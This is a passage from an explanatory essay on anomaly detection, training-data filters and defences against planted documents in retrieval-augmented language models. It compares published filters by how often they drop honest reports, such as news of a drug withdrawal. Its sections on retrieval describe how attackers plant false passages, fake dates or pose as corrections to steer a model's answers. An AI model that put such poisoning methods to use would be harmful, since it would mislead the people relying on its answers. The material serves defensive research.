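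*FPR95* is the share of unfamiliar inputs that still pass when the threshold lets 95% of familiar ones through. The letters stand for "false-positive rate", and because most researchers in this field count "familiar" as the positive result, a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the detector wrongly accepts. The rate of wrongly rejected familiar inputs is fixed at 5%. In Liu and colleagues' tests on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the average FPR95 was 51% with the softmax score and 33% with the energy score. The average AUROC hardly changed, rising from 90.9 to 91.9.

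Neither figure accounts for how common unfamiliar inputs are. When they are rare, even a detector that does well on both measures can raise mostly false alarms. The 5% false rejection rate also holds only for inputs like those the developers used to set the threshold, and the actual rate can be much higher if the world changes.

### Familiar is not the same as true

Perplexity scores have little to do with truth. Suppose a ten-token sentence says that a drug has been "approved", and a model gives each token a probability of 1/10. The sentence has a perplexity of 10. If the drug is later withdrawn, a true sentence would replace "approved" with "withdrawn", a word the model might give a probability of only 1 in 10,000 because its training data suggest "approved". That one change doubles the perplexity to about 20, so a strict filter might reject the true sentence even though the outdated, false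 one still scores 10.

In a 1,000-token article, the same word raises the perplexity only to 10.07. The score of a long text mostly reflects its style, so a fluent hoax passes while a true report full of new names or in clumsy translation looks strange. An attacker can also get a language model to write the hoax, which tends to make its perplexity low. (Some developers use perplexity to filter retrieved documents, as the next section describes.)

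Image detectors can also score harmless unfamiliar images as stranger than hostile ones. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested detectors for CIFAR-10 on several kinds of unfamiliar image. Photographs with small changes designed to fool a classifier scored closer to ordinary photographs than pictures of butterflies or handwritten digits did. The detectors separated each kind from ordinary photographs well, but the scores of the different kinds overlapped so much that the kinds were hard to tell apart, and an alarm therefore gives little indication of whether the input is hostile or merely new.

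### Foreign data with higher likelihood

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that likelihood can fail badly even at recognising familiar data. Many researchers had expected it to be the most principled score, since a generative model is trained to make its training data probable. Nalisnick's team trained Glow, a generative model, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each colour value in an image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

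A model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs needed 3.46 bits per value to encode new CIFAR-10 photographs, but only 2.39 to encode pictures of house numbers. Each image has 3,072 values, so a house number took about 3,300 fewer bits than a photograph. A model trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than new pictures of clothing. Two other types of generative model showed the same effect. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than new house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues analysed a simplified version of Glow and traced the effect partly to the lower variance of house-number images, which puts them near the middle of the range that the model has learned.

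Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested a remedy based on the observation that the most probable outcome can be very atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 600. Their test therefore rejects inputs whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. It caught the foreign data in several of the difficult cases. However, it doesn't help with true reports of rare events, because it still rejects inputs with unusually low likelihood.

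### Why a perfect model would not settle it

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect model of the data wouldn't settle what is anomalous. For continuous data, a model gives a probability *density*, which is probability per unit of whatever the data measure, so its value depends on the choice of unit.

Suppose a machine cuts paper squares with sides between 0 and 10 cm, and every length is equally common. The probability density is the same for all lengths, so a detector that flags low-density inputs would not single out any square. You could record the same squares by area, or by 1 divided by the length, without losing any information. But if you record areas, the density is nine times higher for a 1 cm square than for a 9 cm one, so the detector would flag the large squares. If you record 1 divided by the length, it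 would flag the small ones.

In general, if an invertible function *f* converts one description into another, the density changes like this:

density of *f*(*x*) = density of *x* / |∂*f*/∂*x*|

The denominator measures how much *f* stretches the space around *x*. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, some choice of *f* can give every input any density you like. They also prove that another choice of *f* can swap the densities of a normal and an anomalous input without changing the overall distribution.

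Their most intuitive example is a black picture with a few white dots. About one pixel in 1,000 is white, and nearly all the rest are shades close to black. The dark pixels are spread over about 1,000 times as many shades, so they have the same density as the white ones. A perfect density model therefore passes the white pixels and flags a particular dark grey that no viewer would notice.

Text has probabilities instead of densities, so the proof doesn't carry over directly. But Le Lan and Dinh note that text has a similar problem, because the probability of a message depends on how developers divide it into tokens and on the language it is written in.

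They think dividing the density of an input among normal data by its density among anomalies is more promising. This ratio doesn't depend on the units, but it requires a guess about what anomalies look like. It has the same form as the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, and a likelihood score provides only the numerator.

An example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the other half matters. It can be restated with a thermometer whose readings follow a bell curve around 20 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C. When the thermometer breaks, it reads 2 °C too high on average, with the same spread. Readings of 18 °C and 22 °C are equally rare when it works, but 22 °C is about seven times more likely from a broken thermometer, while 18 °C is about 400 times more likely from a working one. A detector with a perfect model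 of normal readings rates both as equally suspicious and has an AUROC of 0.86. A detector that rates warmer readings as more suspicious has an AUROC of 0.92, although it contains no model of normal temperatures.

### The wrong question

Li and colleagues extend this objection to scores based on classifiers. A classifier is trained only to tell its classes apart, so it need not learn what distinguishes them from everything else. Feature scores measure whether an input has unusual features, and softmax and energy scores measure the classifier's uncertainty about the label. Neither kind of score measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

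When a classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 0.537. The opposite mistake occurs with familiar inputs that are hard to label. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection, show several of its 1,000 kinds of object at once. Classifiers are rightly unsure how to label these, and their uncertainty separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Unfamiliar text can also be mistaken for familiar text. At the usual threshold, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% and 92% of the sentence pairs from two other collections as familiar.

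Detection improves only slowly as models get larger. Even in a very large image model, some unfamiliar images had features so similar to those of familiar ones that the best possible score based on those features would fall more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC. Another popular fix, *outlier exposure*, trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of unfamiliar images. This improved detection on most tests with new kinds of object, but reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed.

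### When detection is learnable

Theorists had already found limits of this kind. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied when a detector trained only on familiar data can succeed. They extended the work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call detection learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best possible performance as the number of training examples grows, whatever the unfamiliar data are within a given set of possibilities.

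They prove that this is impossible in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Roughly, the same training data are compatible with many kinds of unfamiliar data. An algorithm that has only the training data must choose the same detector for all of them, and no single detector suits them all. For some sets of possibilities, detection is impossible even without overlap.

Their positive results hold under narrower conditions. With ordinary neural networks and no overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, detection is learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite. It is also learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones clearly differ from the familiar ones in both subject and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. True and false reports of a drug withdrawal can be almost identical in subject and style, which is nearly the opposite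 of the favourable image case.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find this view too pessimistic because detectors work reasonably well in practice. They distinguish *uniform* learnability, where a fixed number of examples is enough in every case, from *non-uniform* learnability, where the number can depend on the case. Several problems that are impossible to learn under the uniform definition become learnable under the non-uniform one, but developers may not know in advance how many examples they need.

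Some experimental evidence also favours the detectors. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same kind of network. Scores based on the classifier's confidence did much worse when the familiar images were ones it had misclassified, as expected from Li and colleagues' argument. But the results also showed a real ability to tell unfamiliar objects from the most difficult familiar ones. Some bad results come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark's "unfamiliar" set contained a class on which the model had trained, and correcting the procedure raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

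These replies weaken the claim that the whole approach is misguided, but they don't resolve the difficulty with close cases. Many surprising truths are close cases because they concern familiar subjects and differ in one respect from what is usually said about them.

### New objects and old objects in new conditions

The most useful tests for false rejection include familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions, such as a sketch of a dog or a car in fog. A good detector should accept these and still reject new kinds of object. Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, compared ten detectors with and without such images. These are the averages for two of them over five sets of new objects, using the same type of network:

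| Detector | Familiar images used in the test | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | Ordinary photographs | 82.0 | 57.5% |
| Energy score | Photographs and changed conditions | 67.5 | 71.4% |
| Dai and colleagues' detector | Ordinary photographs | 86.0 | 47.3% |
| Dai and colleagues' detector | Photographs and changed conditions | 73.2 | 63.2% |

On the most difficult set of new objects, the energy score's performance fell from 67.3 to 51.8, close to chance. So a detector can seem adequate until the test includes familiar things whose appearance has changed.

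Dai and colleagues' method divides an image into regions, predicts a class for each, and checks whether the same combination of classes occurred in training. A dog next to a shark in the sea would count as suspicious. The method improves detection on average, but it repeats the earlier mistake with combinations, because a genuine photograph of a dog near a shark would count as equally suspicious.

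*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a detector that checks whether an object has the right parts in a plausible arrangement. A language model lists the parts for each known class. In a test with photographs of birds, where some species counted as known and the others as new, this detector had an AUROC of 95.2, against 76.9 for the energy score. It also performed well when known objects appeared in clutter or from odd angles, while most other detectors got noticeably worse. The method works because a bucket photographed from above still has a bucket's parts. It's not obvious what the equivalent parts of a true news report would be.

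Another approach lets the detector adapt. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, consider a stream of images in which fog or camera noise affects known and new objects alike. Under such changes, some detectors that rely on training data fell to an AUROC of about 0.5, though the two groups could still be separated along the right axis. The new method keeps a running average of each group's features and scores an image by which average it is closer to. On one set of distorted images, its AUROC was 15 points higher than that of established methods.

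The method has to guess which images belong to which group, so it can get the two averages the wrong way round, and its later guesses then preserve the mistake. Lee and colleagues therefore compare the averages with the classifier's confidence from time to time and swap them if necessary. In the main tests, half of the images in each batch showed new objects, which favours a method that has to find the new group by itself, although they also tested other proportions.

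### Rare and wrong examples in training data

Developers also filter training data, and they risk confusing "unlikely" with "false" there too. A model's *loss* on a training example measures how badly it predicts the given answer, usually as minus the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that answer. For text, the average loss per token is the logarithm of the perplexity. A photograph of a cat labelled "dog" has a high loss, but so does a correctly labelled photograph of a rare breed.

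Networks tend to learn common patterns first and fit wrong labels later. *Co-teaching* (Han and colleagues, 2018) uses this tendency by training two networks, each of which picks low-loss examples for the other to train on. This protects against many random labelling errors, but networks also learn rare correct examples late, so the method can discard those too.

Vitaly Feldman explained why this matters in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020). Many kinds of data have a long tail, with a few common types and a great many rare ones. An example that appears only once among *n* training examples may represent a type that makes up about 1/*n* of future data, or it may be an outlier or an error that will hardly ever recur. The algorithm can't distinguish these cases from a single example. Memorising it is usually the better choice, because memorising a useless example does little harm,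 while ignoring a useful one reduces accuracy.

Suppose there are 500 rare types, each making up 1 in 10,000 photographs. In a training set of 10,000, about 184 of them will appear exactly once. If the set also contains 100 isolated labelling errors, a filter that removes every one-off example discards about 184 correct photographs along with the 100 mislabelled ones. The lost types make up about 1.8% of future photographs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found support for this in image classifiers, where removing the examples that networks had to memorise reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

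In *A Tale of Two Long Tails* (2021), D'souza and colleagues tried to tell rare examples from noisy ones by giving an image classifier extra, altered copies of the examples it was unsure about. The idea is that more views of a rare breed should help the model learn it, while more views of a mislabelled cat give it nothing consistent to learn. The two kinds of example did respond at different rates. This suggests that testing a strange example in this way can reveal more than its loss alone, although the test requires extra training.

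It is now more common to have software flag suspicious labels and people check them. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller did this with ten widely used data sets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). On average, reviewers confirmed an error in only 51% of the flagged examples they checked, so deleting flagged examples automatically would have removed nearly one correctly labeled example for each mislabeled one.

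Filters on training text are harder to check, because pages aren't labeled as good or bad. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish sources the company considered good, including Wikipedia and books, from web pages in general. It mostly kept pages that resembled the good sources, but also kept some others at random. Under the published formula, a page with the lowest score had about a 1 in 500 chance of being kept, and one with a score halfway up the scale had about a 1 in 40 chance.

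Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas. It also scored factually reliable and unreliable news sites about equally. The scores therefore mostly measured resemblance to certain kinds of writing, and the filter was more likely to discard true reports from people whose communities rarely appear in such writing.

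Later filters use different standards for good writing. For FineWeb-Edu (2024), an open data set, researchers at Hugging Face had a language model rate several hundred thousand web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They trained a small classifier on the ratings and kept only pages that scored at least 3, which removed more than 90% of the text. Models trained on the remainder did better on tests of school and university knowledge, so the filter works for its purpose. But clear explanations of established subjects get high ratings, and a two-line notice that a drug is no longer safe would probably score low.

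## Filters that remove retrieved documents which disagree

A system that answers questions from retrieved documents can judge them by comparing them with each other. If nine documents give one answer and the tenth gives another, the tenth is usually wrong. Several defences against planted documents rely on this, and they make known attacks much less successful. But they can also remove the first accurate report that something has changed.

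### Why retrieval systems filter

Retrieval systems usually give a model no more than about twenty documents per question, so an attacker needs to get only a few false ones among them. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, put one planted passage among ten and found that, without a defence, models gave the attacker's answer from about 2% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, the questions and the attack. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, cite an earlier attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted passages per question.

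One passage can have this much influence partly because genuine passages are often vague. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 70% of retrieved documents don't directly contain the right answer, so a document with a clear answer has little competition. The same is true of an accurate report about a new development, and a filter that looks for unusual influence may remove it too.

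Most of these filters assume an *honest majority*, meaning that attackers planted fewer than half of the retrieved documents. This is often realistic for web search, where it's hard for attackers to get many pages into the top results. But many of the filters also need the honest documents to agree with one another. If most of the honest pages are out of date, such a filter can remove an up-to-date page because it disagrees with them.

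### Voting and contradiction

RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, limits each document to one vote. In the version that Choudhary and colleagues describe, the model answers the question once for each document, without seeing the others. A program then extracts keywords from these answers and keeps those that occur in more answers than the number of planted documents the developers allow for. If they allow for one planted document in ten, a keyword has to occur in at least two answers. The model writes its final answer from the remaining keywords. If no keyword occurs often enough, the model uses all the keywords. If the separate answers contain no keywords at all, it ignores the documents and answers from what it learned in training.

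Having the model answer from each document separately and then taking a vote makes it hard for a single document to control the answer, but the model can't combine facts from two documents. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) objects that voting on keywords or on the next word loses a lot of information, because it's hard to define a majority among free-form texts.

Their own filter looks for contradictions instead. The model again answers from each document separately. A second model, trained to detect contradictions between statements, compares every pair of answers and links the two documents if it puts the probability of a contradiction above 0.5. The filter then finds the largest group of documents with no links between them and passes only that group to the first model. If two groups are equally large, it picks the one with the higher-ranked search results, since attackers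 find it harder to reach the top.

Shen and colleagues prove that this filter almost always removes every planted document if there are enough documents, at most a fifth of them are planted and the contradiction model rarely makes mistakes. With a perfect contradiction model, the filter would keep exactly the honest documents whenever they were in the majority. But the proof counts any contradiction detected between two honest documents as a mistake, even if it is real. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover cases where an honest old page and an honest new page disagree because the world has changed.

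### Similarity, memory and attention

TrustRAG relies on the observation that documents attackers plant for the same question tend to resemble each other. Its first stage turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, sorts the documents into two clusters and removes a cluster if its members are too alike. It also checks how many words the documents share, so that it doesn't throw out a cluster in which one planted document sits among honest ones. This stage needs honest documents to differ from one another more than planted ones do, but it doesn't need most of the documents to be honest.

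In the second stage, the model first writes down what it already knows about the question. It then compares this with the remaining documents, groups consistent information, and discards documents that conflict with it or seem irrelevant. Finally, it decides whether to rely on its own knowledge or on the documents. Zhou and colleagues describe the model's knowledge as a consensus drawn from its training data, but if a fact changed after training, that consensus is another outdated source.

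Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025) complain in *SeCon-RAG* that filters like these discard useful documents along with harmful ones. The first stage of their method is more cautious, because it removes a document only if two tests both flag it. One test looks for tight clusters of documents, and the other compares the connections a document makes between people, things and events with those in ten documents that the researchers had checked by hand. If each test wrongly flagged 10% of honest documents, and their mistakes were independent, the two together would remove only 1% of honest documents.

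The next stage of SeCon-RAG is stricter. The model checks whether each document fits the question, agrees with the other documents and is consistent with the model's existing knowledge, and it discards any it doesn't rate as trustworthy. A report of a recent change fits the question but is likely to fail the other two checks. This stage also prevents more attacks than the earlier, cautious one. In a test with heavy poisoning, switching off the cautious stage raised the attack's success rate from 8% to 25%, while switching off the strict stage raised it to 56%.

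*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) describes RAGDefender, a filter that relies entirely on similarity. It uses the way retrieved documents cluster and the words they share to estimate how many are planted, then removes that many of the documents most similar to one another. Because it treats agreement as suspicious, it can work even when most of the documents are planted. With four planted passages for every genuine one, it reduced the success rate of attacks on Google's Gemini model from 89% to 2%.

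The AV Filter of Choudhary and colleagues removes retrieved passages based on how the model uses them. As a language model writes, it computes *attention weights*, which determine how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. The filter adds up the attention each passage receives while the model writes its answer and converts the totals into percentages, so ten passages that receive equal attention get 10% each. If the variance of the percentages is above 26.2, the filter removes the passage with the highest share and recalculates, until the variance is low enough or it has removed as many passages as the developers allow. With ten passages, one has to receive about a quarter of the attention to exceed this threshold if the other nine share the rest equally.

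The filter requires that planted passages be in the minority, that the honest passages agree on the right answer, and that at least two of them support it. Choudhary and colleagues state these requirements and warn that if very few honest passages contain the right answer, the filter may remove them.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a more recent filter, has a separate model read the question alone and then together with each document. It records how each document changes that model's internal state, subtracts the change common to all the documents, and measures how far each one lies from the centre of the group. It passes only the documents closest to the centre, at most half of the total, to the model that answers. Quan and colleagues argue that a false claim leaves a trace in these internal states that attackers can't easily remove. But the filter measures distance from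 the majority, and its proof assumes that honest documents lie close together and that planted ones don't. A true report that contradicts all the others could lie as far from the centre as a planted one.

### Nine old pages and one new one

In the earlier drug withdrawal example, nine pages from last year recommend the drug and one accurately reports that it was withdrawn yesterday. Another patient might ask about a drug that is still on sale. Nine pages correctly recommend it, but an attacker has planted a tenth that reports a withdrawal. In both cases, nine pages agree and one contradicts them.

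In both cases, the word "withdrawn" occurs in only one of RobustRAG's ten answers, so RobustRAG drops it if "recommended" or a similar word occurs in two or more. ReliabilityRAG finds a group of nine and a group of one, and keeps the nine. Even if the new report is the top search result, this doesn't change, because rank only breaks ties. The report would survive only if at least four other pages also reported the withdrawal. TrustRAG's second stage compares the report with nine pages and with the model's memory, all of which contradict it. The AV Filter may keep the report if the model ignores it, but is likely to remove it if the model bases its answer on it, because the report then attracts attention.

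A filter that looks only at which pages agree cannot distinguish a lone page that is wrong from one that is right, so its accuracy depends on the questions people ask. Suppose one page contradicts nine others in each of 10,000 cases. In 9,500 of them, the question concerns a settled fact and the lone page is wrong. In the other 500, the fact has just changed and the lone page is right. A filter that always removes the lone page is right in 95% of these cases but wrong about every recent change.

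Pages written last year would recommend the drug whether or not the agency withdrew it yesterday, so the agreement of the nine older pages has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence against the withdrawal. If the tenth page gave a different chemical formula for the drug, the agreement of the other nine would count, because their writers could have known the formula. A filter that counts votes treats these two cases the same. A filter that checks dates can ignore the pages that are too old to bear on the question and weigh the one remaining report against the prior. In the earlier calculation for a local news site, such a report raised the probability of a withdrawal to about 8%, which is too low to justify believing the report but far too high to justify deleting it.

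Dates can't settle the matter if there may be an attacker, because an attacker can also invent a recent change. Kumar and Sahaym note that some attacks present a false claim as a correction or an update, and that attackers control the date and author printed on their own pages. The system then needs evidence that the attacker doesn't control, such as a reliable record of who published the page, or an entry in the agency's own register. (The next section covers scores for the reliability of sources.)

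Agreement filters start to favour new information once most of the retrieved pages include it, and they may then remove the outdated pages. They therefore mainly delay the new information, but the delay can be long when it concerns a drug that thousands of old pages recommend. Similarity filters can go wrong later, when many pages repeat the new information. After a news agency reports an event, dozens of sites may print its text almost word for word, and TrustRAG's first stage and RAGDefender look for clusters of nearly identical pages that make a surprising claim. Similarity filters could therefore mistake a true report for a coordinated attack only a day after agreement filters treated it as an outlier.

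### How many honest passages the filters remove

Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoning. Twelve did not report how often the defence wrongly rejected honest documents at the threshold it would actually use. Most reported how often attacks succeeded and how often the system answered correctly, measures that show the effect of lost documents only indirectly.

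They then tested ten defences, including one of their own, on the same documents. They used four collections of between 21,000 and 34,000 documents each, containing general, medical, financial and legal text. For each collection they planted five passages per question, retrieved ten candidates for each of 40 test questions, and recorded which ones each defence removed. TrustRAG's first stage wrongly rejected 24.4% of honest passages on average, and a contradiction filter based on ReliabilityRAG rejected 42.0%:

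| Collection | TrustRAG, first stage: honest passages removed | TrustRAG, first stage: planted passages kept | Contradiction filter: honest passages removed | Contradiction filter: planted passages kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 14.9% | 0.0% | 45.8% | 93.5% |
| Medical | 1.4% | 0.0% | 18.5% | 100.0% |
| Financial | 66.5% | 0.9% | 53.2% | 96.1% |
| Legal | 14.7% | 0.4% | 50.7% | 79.3% |
| Average | 24.4% | 0.3% | 42.0% | 92.2% |

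TrustRAG's first stage removed almost every planted passage, but how many genuine passages it also removed depended heavily on the collection. It removed two thirds of the genuine financial passages, perhaps because company reports use so many of the same phrases. The contradiction filter did worse than removing passages at random, since it rejected 42% of the genuine passages and only about 8% of the planted ones.

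This test was unfair to the contradiction filter, whose guarantee allows for at most a fifth of the documents to be planted. Here, up to half of the ten candidates were. Five planted passages that support each other can form the largest consistent group, and the filter then removes the genuine passages that contradict them. The result still matters because a group of outdated pages could have the same effect.

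Some filters rejected fewer honest passages. RAGDefender rejected 5.7% of them and missed about 12% of planted ones, though the test suited it because the planted passages came in groups of similar texts. A simple perplexity filter rejected only 0.3% of honest passages, but it missed every planted passage in two of the four collections.

The figures have other limits. Forty questions per collection is a small sample, and for three of the collections Kumar and Sahaym generated the planted text themselves from published templates. They also wrote their own versions of most of the filters. Their contradiction filter scored the documents with a small model, whereas ReliabilityRAG compares answers that a language model writes from each document. They found that a bug in an earlier draft had made their version of another filter reject 94.5% of honest medical passages. The corrected version rejected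 3.5%.

They ran the original code of two filters on general questions, using text from a well-known attack. TrustRAG's first stage removed 12.2% of honest passages, close to the 14.9% removed by their own version. In another run, the filter saw only the top five search results, as it does in its original code. All five were planted for 86 of 100 questions, and the filter removed everything for 84 questions, leaving the model with no documents. That blocks the attack, but the honest passages further down the list don't reach the model either.

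These rates don't measure how often the filters would reject honest passages when nobody is attacking. Planted passages add contradictions, so the contradiction filter might reject far fewer honest passages in ordinary use. But honest passages with surprising information are probably rejected at higher rates than these averages.

### Whether a few lost passages matter

Choudhary and colleagues reply that losing a few honest passages rarely changes the answer when most of the others are honest too. They therefore set the AV Filter's threshold to catch more planted passages, even though this causes more false alarms. The filter removed at least one passage from about 24% of the sets that contained no planted passages. This figure can't be compared directly with Kumar and Sahaym's 24.4%, which is a share of passages rather than sets. The filter usually received ten passages per question and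 removed at most one, in which case 24% of sets works out to about 2.4% of honest passages.

According to Choudhary and colleagues, the filter lowered accuracy by only 4 to 6 percentage points on average when there was no attack, and its benefits were often large. In one test with news questions, it cut the success rate of an attack on Llama 2 from 88% to 5% and raised the share of correct answers under attack from 6% to 60%. The filter is clearly worthwhile for a system that faces frequent attacks.

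But some losses were larger than the average. In one test with Wikipedia passages, the filter reduced accuracy from 59% to 43% when it counted only the five most attended words in each passage, but caused no loss when it counted every word. Losses also varied with RAGSentinel, which passes on at most five of ten documents. Across nine combinations of models and question sets without an attack, it lowered accuracy by 0 to 15 points, with an average of 6. Quan and colleagues report that it seldom misclassifies an honest document, but their measure counts only documents that lie too far from the centre, not those that it drops to stay within the limit of five.

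The reply also depends on other documents containing the same answer. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and for five of them only one of the ten retrieved passages contains the answer. If the AV Filter removed passages at random at the measured rate, each of the five questions would have about a 2.4% chance of losing its only source. But the filter removes the passage that attracts the most attention, which may well be the only one that answers the question. If it removed all five passages and did no other harm, accuracy would fall by up to 5 points, which is within the reported range of 4 to 6. The average therefore can't distinguish a small loss spread across many questions from a failure on almost every question that only one document can answer.

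A test on facts that have recently changed would help to settle this. Kumar and Sahaym planned to include legitimate updates but cut that part of the study, and they never tested whether the filters can tell a planted passage from an honest correction. Choudhary and colleagues came closer by using RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current news. One question was how many of the six planned central towers of the Sagrada Familia in Barcelona are complete. The right answer was five. The planted passage gave three, as would an honest page written when only three towers were finished. On the open-ended news questions, the effect of the version of the filter that counts every word ranged from an 8-point loss in accuracy to a 1-point gain, depending on the model. But these figures don't separate questions answered by many pages from any answered by only one.

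Other common tests can hardly detect the problem. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues with the model Mistral Nemo, TrustRAG, which checks documents against the model's memory, was exactly as accurate as an unfiltered system on three sets of questions when there was no attack. But on one of those sets, Natural Questions, the model answered 70% of the questions correctly without any documents and 69% with them, so a filter that discarded every document newer than the model's training data could have passed that test.

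## Weighting retrieved documents by their source

The filters in the previous section treat every document alike, whether it comes from a drug regulator or an anonymous forum. Some systems instead score each source's reliability and give more weight to documents from better sources. A well-rated source can then outweigh nine bad pages. But an accurate report that contradicts the other pages is at a further disadvantage if its source has a low score.

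### Where the scores come from

The simplest method is a fixed list. Organisations such as NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check rate news outlets, and Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, used their ratings as a standard for judging how well language models assess news sites. Developers can also write their own list. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave each type of source a weight and ranked documents by

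score = similarity to the question × weight of the source type

The weights included 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.40 for users' posts and 0.35 for unknown sources. A page from an unknown source that matches the question perfectly therefore ranks below a peer-reviewed article with a similarity of only 0.37.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested source weighting on ten medical questions and 120 documents, ten of which were hostile. The share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%, but the share of hostile ones fell only from 32% to 28%. On two questions, one about cancer screening and one about treatments, weighting did worse than no weighting, raising the number of hostile documents in the top five from one to two. They suggest that the weights pushed down honest documents from low-rated sources and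 let hostile ones move up. Ten questions are too few to settle much. The hostile documents were also labelled as users' posts or AI-generated text, which made the test easier, because most real attackers wouldn't label theirs that way.

Developers can also check a source's earlier claims against the facts. This gives the best scores, but human fact-checkers are slow and expensive, so developers can score only a few sources this way.

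The third method, *truth discovery*, scores sources by how well they agree with each other. This is circular, since a source is reliable if its claims are true, and a claim is probably true if reliable sources make it. A program avoids this problem by starting with a guess and repeatedly updating it. In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), Google researchers used a program that assumed by default that every source was 80% accurate, and calculated from this how probable each claim was. It then set each source's accuracy to the average probability of its claims, and repeated both steps until the numbers stopped changing much.

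The program used 2.8 billion facts that Google's software had extracted from the web to score about 119 million pages. Dong and colleagues checked 100 sites with scores above 0.9 by hand and found 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a high PageRank, Google's measure of how many links lead to a page. Fifteen gossip sites, nearly all with a high PageRank, scored in the bottom half for reliability. So reliability scores can help small, accurate sites that rank low on measures of popularity.

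However, the researchers' answer key favoured old information. It marked a claim as false if Freebase, a public database, had a different value for the same fact. If Freebase still listed a company's previous director, a page that correctly named the new one counted as wrong.

### One strong source against eight weak ones

Once sources have scores, the system has to combine them. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) builds on a result that Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982. If there are two possible answers, the sources make mistakes independently, and each source's reliability *r* is known, the best rule is to give each source the weight

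log(*r* / (1 − *r*))

and choose the answer with the larger total. This is Bayes' rule with even prior odds. Each source contributes a likelihood ratio of *r*/(1 − *r*), and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying ratios.

Suppose a medical reference site with a reliability of 0.95 says that a drug is on sale, while local news sites with a reliability of 0.6 report that a regulator has withdrawn it. The reference site's weight is log 19, or 2.94, and each local site's is log 1.5, or 0.41.

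| Local sites reporting the withdrawal | Their total weight | Probability of withdrawal if the reference page is current | Probability if the page is older than the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 7% | 60% |
| 7 | 2.84 | 47% | 94% |
| 8 | 3.24 | 57% | 96% |

The reference site narrowly outweighs seven local sites, but not eight. That is reasonable if its page is current. But a page from last month is no evidence about a withdrawal yesterday, so its weight should be zero. With that weight, seven local reports make the withdrawal 94% likely (last column), yet the ordinary vote picks the outdated answer. The site's 0.95 is based mostly on settled facts, which don't show how quickly it updates its pages. If it updates one page in ten on the first day, an unchanged page should get a weight of only about 0.1.

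The table assumes even prior odds. If the prior were 1 in 10,000 and each local report had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, eight reports would raise the probability to only 0.26%. But as with the newspaper in the lottery example, a site's average accuracy can greatly understate a specific report's strength as evidence.

The eight reports also have to be independent, and *Data Fusion* (2015) describes a way to detect copying. A fact usually has one true value and many possible false ones, so two sources that share many false values have probably copied, while shared true values are only weak evidence of copying. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) makes this faster and discounts the copiers' votes. But the program first has to determine which values are false. If it relies on outdated sources, several local sites that are repeatedly right about new events will seem to share errors, and it may wrongly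 treat them as copiers. It is also unlikely to detect copying among old pages, because the outdated values they share will seem true.

### How RA-RAG estimates reliability and votes

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, apply truth discovery to retrieval. Their system, RA-RAG, keeps each source's documents separate and estimates reliability from a set of test questions:

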